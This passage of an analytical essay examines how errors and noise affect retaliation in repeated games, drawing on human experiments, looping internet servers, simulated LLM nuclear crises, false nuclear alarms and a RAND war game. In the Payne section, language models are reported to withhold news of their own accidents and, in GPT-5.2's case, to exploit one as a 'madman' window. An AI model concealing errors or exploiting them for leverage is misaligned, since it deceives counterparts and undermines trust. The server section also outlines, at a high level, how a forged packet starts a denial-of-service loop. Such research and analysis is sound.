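In Kollock's simulation, stingy rules beat forgiving ones at high error rates. This is right at the extreme, because if half of all moves go wrong, the other side's behaviour no longer depends on the player's own, and the player may as well defect every time. But Bendor, Kramer and Swistak objected that the simulation's rules were not representative. If so, it can't show the error rate at which stingy rules begin to do better.

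Van Lange and colleagues cite Kollock among the researchers who showed that generous versions of tit for tat handle noise better than the strict one. The two findings are compatible if generosity does better than stinginess below some error rate and worse above it. Molander reasoned that this threshold is 20% with the usual payoffs and equal error rates. At Donninger's error rate of 10%, well below that threshold, tit for two tats still beat tit for tat.

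### People playing people

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 volunteers at Harvard to play repeated games anonymously on computers. After each round the game continued with a probability of 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one the partner had intended.

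Cooperating cost a player something and gave the partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, players cooperated 32% of the time, and defecting in every round earned the most. When it was two to four times the cost, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more.

At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with fewer errors or none. They estimated which strategies people were using by finding the mixture of 11 simple strategies that best fitted the moves in each player's last four games.

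| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 58 | 90 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using tit for tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share using tit for two or three tats | 0% | 66% | 29% |
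| Estimated share always defecting | 7% | 5% | 23% |

People became much slower to retaliate once they knew that moves could go wrong. Many wrote afterwards that they had taken a partner's first defection for an error. Kindness doesn't seem to explain this tolerance, because players who gave more to a stranger in a separate game at the end were no more likely to tolerate a defection.

When the error rate rose from one in 16 to one in eight, players instead let fewer first defections pass, though the difference was only marginally significant, and the share of constant defectors rose clearly. Fudenberg and colleagues found the drop in tolerance surprising. It goes in the same direction as Kollock's simulation, but most players at the higher error rate still used tolerant strategies, and those strategies still earned the most.

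Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, although evolutionary models had predicted it for exactly these payoffs. It would have earned 25.4 points a game, compared with 29.7 for tit for two tats, the most successful strategy in use. Defecting first and then playing tit for two tats would have earned very slightly more than tit for two tats alone, but players did not discover this.

Tit for tat earned 29.0 points, only 2% less than tit for two tats. This is weak support for installing a simple retaliating program, because the score was mostly due to human partners whose tolerance made up for the program's lack of it. Leaving out the constant defectors, tit for tat earned about 37 points against the people in the experiment. Two tit-for-tat programs playing each other under the same conditions would average about 30.5 points a game, while two players who always cooperated would get 42.

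Eight rounds is also a very short game. In an endless game with the same payoffs and errors, two tit-for-tat programs would fall to an average of 3 points a round, or 24 for every eight rounds. The experiment shows that people can learn within 90 minutes to allow for errors, but it can't show how a rule that never learns would do over thousands of rounds against another such rule.

The players in this experiment always agreed on which moves were made, even if they didn't know whether the other player had intended them. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, published in 2009, that was closer to the case of a faulty sensor. Its players never saw each other's moves, only a noisy signal that depended on what both had done. They mostly chose whether to cooperate or retaliate based on the latest signal alone. But both players saw the same signal, so they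 could not have conflicting records like the neighbours with separate microphones.

### People playing a strict or a generous program

Van Lange and colleagues tested the case where only one side follows a fixed rule. Each of their 205 participants played against a program but believed it was another person. In every round, both sides had ten coins and chose how many to give away. A coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver, so both gained if both were generous.

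The strict program gave six coins at first and then exactly as many as it had last received. The generous one started the same way but then gave one coin more than it had last received, up to ten. In the sessions with noise, the computer took two coins off a gift in eight of the 53 rounds. Only the side whose gift had shrunk knew about it. The results cover the 184 participants who understood the task and did not suspect the set-up.

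| Whose gifts sometimes shrank | Coins given to the strict program | Coins given to the generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Both sides' | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| The participant's | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| The program's | 4.6 | 6.3 |

The figures are the average gifts participants intended. Noise reduced gifts to a strict partner by about 2.6 coins (roughly 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect) but made no significant difference to gifts to a generous one. With noise, the generous program received about 1.5 coins more than the strict one, or around 0.6 standard deviations. Without noise, the strict program received slightly more, though this difference could easily have been chance.

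These people repaired much of the damage themselves. In the sessions where both sides' gifts sometimes shrank, two copies of the strict program would have started with six coins each and copied every lost coin back and forth for the rest of the game. Three errors in the same chain of replies would have reduced its gifts to zero, and both chains would have reached zero by round 36. The average gift over the whole game would have been about 2.3 coins, less than half of what people gave. Two copies of the generous program would have climbed to ten coins by the fifth round and returned to ten within two rounds of every error.

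Strict reciprocity looks less harmful in experiments that pair a person with a program than it would be between two programs. Generosity can also look less effective, since people don't pass on every extra coin they receive.

Klapwijk and Van Lange asked in 2009 whether a generous partner also keeps people's trust. Participants and a program took turns delivering parcels in a virtual city. A fast delivery benefited the sender, but whoever was delivering earned more by going slowly. Roadblocks sometimes delayed the program by seven seconds. The participant could see that the parcel was late but not whether a roadblock had caused the delay.

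The first study, with 204 participants and eight rounds, compared a tit-for-tat program with one that always delivered quickly and one that was always slow. It measured cooperation as the number of seconds left from a 25-second limit. Cooperation with the tit-for-tat program fell from 13.6 seconds without roadblocks to 9.4 when roadblocks delayed half of its deliveries. Trust in the program fell from 4.0 to 2.6 on a seven-point scale. Participants took little advantage of the always-fast program, perhaps because a real delivery takes effort and makes a better impression than a gift of virtual coins. They also had little time in eight rounds to test how far they could exploit it.

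The second study had 122 participants and nine rounds, three of them with a roadblock. It compared tit for tat with a generous program that delivered four seconds faster than the participant had, and a stingy one that was four seconds slower. Roadblocks lowered trust in the tit-for-tat program from 4.2 to 3.2, about 1.1 standard deviations, but lowered trust in the generous one only from 4.3 to 4.2.

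The evidence on behaviour was less clear. Roadblocks reduced cooperation by 1.6 seconds with the tit-for-tat program and by 2.0 seconds with the generous one, so generosity did not protect cooperation over the game as a whole. The programs differed only in how cooperation changed during the game. Participants became more cooperative towards the generous program, while cooperation with tit for tat dipped early and did not recover significantly. Klapwijk and Van Lange suggest that people need time to recognise a partner's generosity, which is plausible, but nine rounds are too few to tell how far cooperation would have improved.

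Two fixed programs have no equivalent of trust ratings. After a hundred rounds of cooperation, a tit-for-tat program still retaliates against a late parcel exactly as it would have at the start. A designer who wants the program to make allowances for a partner's good record has to write them into the rule, as Au and Nau did.

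## What have automated responders done in simulations and in service?

The clearest case of two fixed programs stuck replying to each other comes from ordinary internet servers, which were not built to retaliate. There is much less evidence about machines that were, and most of it comes from simulations and from warning systems whose false alarms people caught in time.

### Servers that answer errors with errors

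A server that receives a garbled request usually replies with an error message. Some servers treat an incoming error message as another garbled request and reply with an error of their own. If two such servers start exchanging messages, each reply triggers another. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, searched the internet for such pairs. An attacker can start the exchange by sending one server a single packet with the other server's address forged as the return address, so that the reply goes to the other server.

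Pan and colleagues describe each server by a function that turns an incoming message into a reply. If x is a message from server B, then A(x) is server A's reply to it, and B(A(x)) is B's reply to that. In the simplest case, the two servers loop if

B(A(x)) = x

because B's second message is the same as its first, and A will answer it in the same way. Longer loops can pass through four or more different messages before x comes round again. The messages don't have to match exactly either. If two error messages differ only in their reference numbers, a server will usually treat them alike.

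Every internet packet carries a counter that prevents it from circulating forever. Each router lowers the counter by one before passing the packet on, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. This can't stop two servers from answering each other in an endless loop, because every reply is a new packet with a fresh counter.

Testing every pair of servers would have been hopeless, since the servers that look up internet names form more than 900 billion pairs on their own. Pan and colleagues therefore studied how each server responds and worked out which pairs would loop:

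1. They sent every server up to 30 handwritten messages, mostly of kinds that a server should not answer.
2. They sorted the replies into groups with the same meaning.
3. They sent samples from each group back to all the servers and recorded which group each new reply belonged to.
4. They drew a map in which every group is a point, and an arrow from one point to another stands for the servers that answer the first kind of message with the second. A closed path on the map is a possible loop.
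5. They tested a sample of pairs from these loops by relaying messages between them through a computer of their own, at no more than three packets a second for each server. They stopped after about 25 messages.

| Service | Servers that replied | Servers in possible loops | Tested pairs that looped | Estimated vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS) | 1,366,000 | 140,000 | 70.1% | 98,000 |
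| Clock setting (NTP) | 1,627,000 | 86,000 | 95.2% | 82,000 |
| Simple file transfer (TFTP) | 149,000 | 23,000 | 84.5% | 19,000 |
| Six older services | 124,000 | 124,000 | 78.1% | 96,000 |

The total is about 296,000 servers. This estimate is probably low, because it treats the share of pairs that looped as the share of servers that can loop, and a pair fails the test if either server is offline. The older services reply to almost any message. One of them answers any message with a quotation, so two servers running it could exchange quotations indefinitely.

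Two servers caught in a loop behave like tit-for-tat players who take turns, where silence is cooperation and an error message is defection. Each server responds only to the last message, so one forged message starts a series of defections that neither program can stop.

A lost packet is the equivalent of a missed defection. These services use a method of transmission that does not resend lost packets, so a single loss should end a simple loop. If the network loses one packet in 10,000, a loop will last 10,000 messages on average, or about eight minutes at 20 messages a second. Pan and colleagues call the loops infinite, but they stopped their tests too early to measure how long one would last.

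Lost messages do less to stop a loop when a server sends several replies to each message. If A sends two replies and B sends one, the number of messages doubles with every exchange and passes a million after 20, unless the network runs out of capacity first. The doubling works like a gain of 2, as with the spread of defection through Kandori's community. Pan and colleagues found servers that sent between two and nine replies, and a few that sent hundreds, but they did not set off a growing loop to observe it.

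### Why the servers have an easier way out

Unlike retaliators, the servers have no payoffs. A server gains nothing by sending an error message, and the message isn't meant to deter anyone. A server can therefore ignore every error message it receives, which amounts to forgiving every defection, without being exploited. A loop stops if one server does this. According to Pan and colleagues, ignoring error messages would by itself prevent the vast majority of the loops they found.

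It would not prevent all of them, because servers that run different services can't read each other's error messages. Each treats the other's error message as a garbled request and replies with an error message of its own. Pan and colleagues produced a loop of this kind between two servers in their laboratory. To prevent such a loop, a server has to leave garbled messages unanswered, so honest users get no explanation when their requests fail.

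A server can also limit the damage by capping the number of replies it sends to one address, but an attacker can wait and start the loop again. Another sign of a loop can be the request's port, the number that identifies a program on a computer. Ordinary users' requests come from temporary ports, so a server can ignore requests that come from another server's usual port. This would break some software, including clock servers that have good reason to contact each other. Networks can block outgoing packets with forged return addresses, but Pan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which more than a fifth of the networks examined did not.

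Programs don't always follow a standard, even when its rules are good. Under the standard for simple file transfer, a server should not acknowledge an error message, yet all nine loops among those servers consisted of error messages. A similar fault in a popular clock-setting program became public in 2009. Pan and colleagues think outdated copies of that program explain some of the loops they found in January 2024.

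According to CISPA's *Loop DoS*, even the attacker can't stop a loop once it has started. When the researchers' institute announced the discovery in March 2024, it knew of no real attack that had used these loops. The observed loops therefore come from short, controlled tests on real servers. These tests show that the mechanism works, but nobody has reported what many such loops would do to the internet.

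### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Unlike a server, a language model can consider whether a message was sent by mistake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. There were 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

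In the simulation, any action a model chose from "Nuclear Signaling" upwards could be changed by an accident, which moved it one to three steps up the ladder. The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The model was told about the accident, but its opponent was shown only the final action. In prisoner's dilemma terms, these accidents were implementation errors, and the noise was purely negative.

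Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and affected about 7% of all moves. The side that had the accident knew about it and so had a good opportunity to show contrition. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent, but none of them did. Some looked for an advantage. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident provided "a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 was unpredictable.

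Payne reports that opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. He sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming character instead of circumstances. The human players in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues did better. They knew that moves could go wrong and often excused a first defection.

This is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Payne illustrates the misreading with two quotations, both about Claude. When Claude made a nuclear demonstration or a more severe move, it went further than it had announced at least 60% of the time, while the chance of an accident was never above 15%. Most of these excesses were therefore probably deliberate, so it was reasonable for an opponent to blame Claude.

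The simulation's design also encouraged suspicion. Each model received a list of the opponent's recent moves and a separate list of the largest excesses, labelled "significant past deceptions", which faded over ten or more turns. Nothing in Payne's description suggests that the second list left out accidents, so one side's large accident could reach the other already labelled as a deception. A model that then called it a deception was partly repeating the simulation's label.

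### Which way the accidents went

The accidents in the simulation only ever made a move more severe, which pushed the results towards war. Real accidents can also make a move less severe, as when an order gets lost, a missile fails to launch, or an officer refuses to fire it. Including such failures would have given the two sides some chances to calm down.

Accidents had their greatest effect at the top of the ladder. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below, so any accident would have caused all-out war. In the other it had chosen several smaller nuclear strikes, and the accident moved it up three steps.

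It would thus be wrong to count three decisions to destroy the other side's cities. A record of final moves makes an accident look like a choice. Payne, who designed the accidents, states clearly in the main text that GPT-5.2 did not choose the two wars, but he still writes in several notes that it "chose Strategic Nuclear War".

Both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars also came on the last turn of their games. The opponent had no chance to retaliate, so these two accidents provide no evidence about how feuds develop. Payne doesn't report a comparison of the same games with and without accidents, which would be needed to find out whether accidents lead to longer or fiercer exchanges.

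The scoring is a further reason for caution, because territory went to the side that escalated more and one side's gain was the other's loss. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who showed restraint did not both earn a reward. A game scored this way is a poor test of reciprocity, though Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of a model from that of its scenarios.

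One of Payne's scenarios tested how models respond to a doubtful warning. Its briefing said that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude opened its game against Gemini by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to avoid. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. By then GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, so Gemini had evidence beyond the briefing.

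The two games differ too much for a fair comparison of the models. But Claude's opening shows that a language model can discount a weak signal without being given a rule for it, which plain tit for tat can't do.

### Language models in plainer games

Simple repeated games make such comparisons easier. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did very badly against them as a result. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) set models against thirteen fixed rules, including tit for tat and a generous version that forgives 10% of defections. Models from different companies and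 generations cooperated differently.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with human players. When opponents kept changing, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models did so more than 80% of the time.

These figures measure how willing a model is to cooperate, not how it responds to a defection that may be a misreading. False alarms would not affect a model that cooperated 80% of the time whatever its opponent did, but a constant defector would earn 4.2 points a round from it with the usual payoffs. Experiments that give models false reports of each other's moves could separate tolerance of errors from unconditional cooperation, but they seem to be rare.

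### False alarms that people stopped

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms, and people decided how to respond to them. The United States had three serious ones within seven months. On 9 November 1979, test data got into the live missile warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined what went wrong. Newspapers wrote that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion because the cause was software that simulated a Soviet attack.

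Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and in a second call he was told there were 2,200 missiles. He was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates these calls to the November alarm.

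The next two alarms came on 3 and 6 June 1980. Screens showed large numbers of missiles, such as 200 or 2,000, but the figures varied between command centres and over time. In testimony, GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a faulty computer chip and lax test procedures.

After the first June alarm, which lasted about half an hour, technicians changed the software to detect the error if it happened again. Three days later a similar error occurred, and the new check did not detect it straight away. Bomber crews started their engines, but no aircraft took off.

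In the best-known Soviet case, in September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles.

A program that retaliated as soon as it received a warning would have fired in each case. The people involved looked for a second source, noticed conflicting displays, or asked whether the supposed attack made sense. Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine would not have fired either, because only nuclear explosions, not reports of missiles, would trigger it. The event that triggers a machine can therefore matter as much as whether a person is watching it.

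A designer could also write some of these checks into a program. It could require two independent sensors to agree, or ignore an attack of implausible size. But the designer has to think of the right check beforehand. In the second June alarm, the software at first missed the error even though the technicians knew exactly which one they were looking for.

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The alarms are better evidence that false warnings will happen than that people will contain them. All of them were false, so they can't show whether the same sceptical officers would have recognised a real attack. A few successes are also weak evidence of how often people would fail.

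The alarms affected the other side despite human review. After American forces took alert measures in November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A letter was a much better reply than a matching alert. If programs in Moscow and the United States had automatically matched each rise in the other side's readiness, the false alarm would have led both sides to keep raising their alert levels.

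### A war game with thinking machines

The RAND Corporation held a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. In its summary of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom their machines had to act.

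Junichi Fukuda described the game's moves for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body. On the advice of its artificial intelligence, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking losses. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

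In what looks like growing retaliation, the replies went from unmanned craft to a crewed submarine and then to whole fleets. It is hard to find a step in Fukuda's account that speed alone explains. He puts more weight on two other causes. The American side did not understand what the machine-directed blockade was for, and destroying unmanned craft seemed low-stakes because nobody died.

People played both sides in this game and decided how their imaginary machines would behave, so the game is better evidence about how people misread machines than about how machines retaliate. Fukuda cautions that a war game's outcome depends on who takes part.

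RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people fight. China was closer to the second arrangement, with machines directing crewed vessels. Its opponents were more careful, but Fukuda notes that this let China choose when to escalate. A government might therefore accept faster machines even if it knew both sides would be safer with slower ones.

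### Automatic replies to cyberattacks

Automatic responses are hardest to avoid in cyber defence. An attacking program can act faster than a person can read a warning, so Fukuda argues that a defender must let machines react, with people "out of the loop", though he adds that this raises the risk of a crisis. The risk depends on whether the machine only blocks a suspicious connection or retaliates by attacking the computer it seems to come from. Blocking may inconvenience an innocent user, but it does no damage to a foreign computer and gives nobody much reason to hit back.

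The best-known report of a plan to automate that second step came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. In 2014 he told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect and block foreign cyberattacks and could also counterattack without human involvement. Snowden objected that an attacker could disguise the source of an attack, so the program might hit an innocent country. The report relies on his account and does not establish that the agency ever used the program to strike back.

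There is no known public record of two automated military or cyber systems retaliating against each other. Governments keep most cyber operations secret, so the absence of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The nearest cases in service are the booksellers' pricing programs, but their responses were not punishments, and neither are those of the servers that can loop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents and speed among the ways AI might destabilise relations between nuclear powers, but stresses how uncertain this still is.

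If such an exchange began, nobody could stop both machines at once. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone when prices fall too fast, because all the traders accept its rules. Rival states have no such authority above them, so each would have to build a limit into its own machine and trust that the other had done the same.
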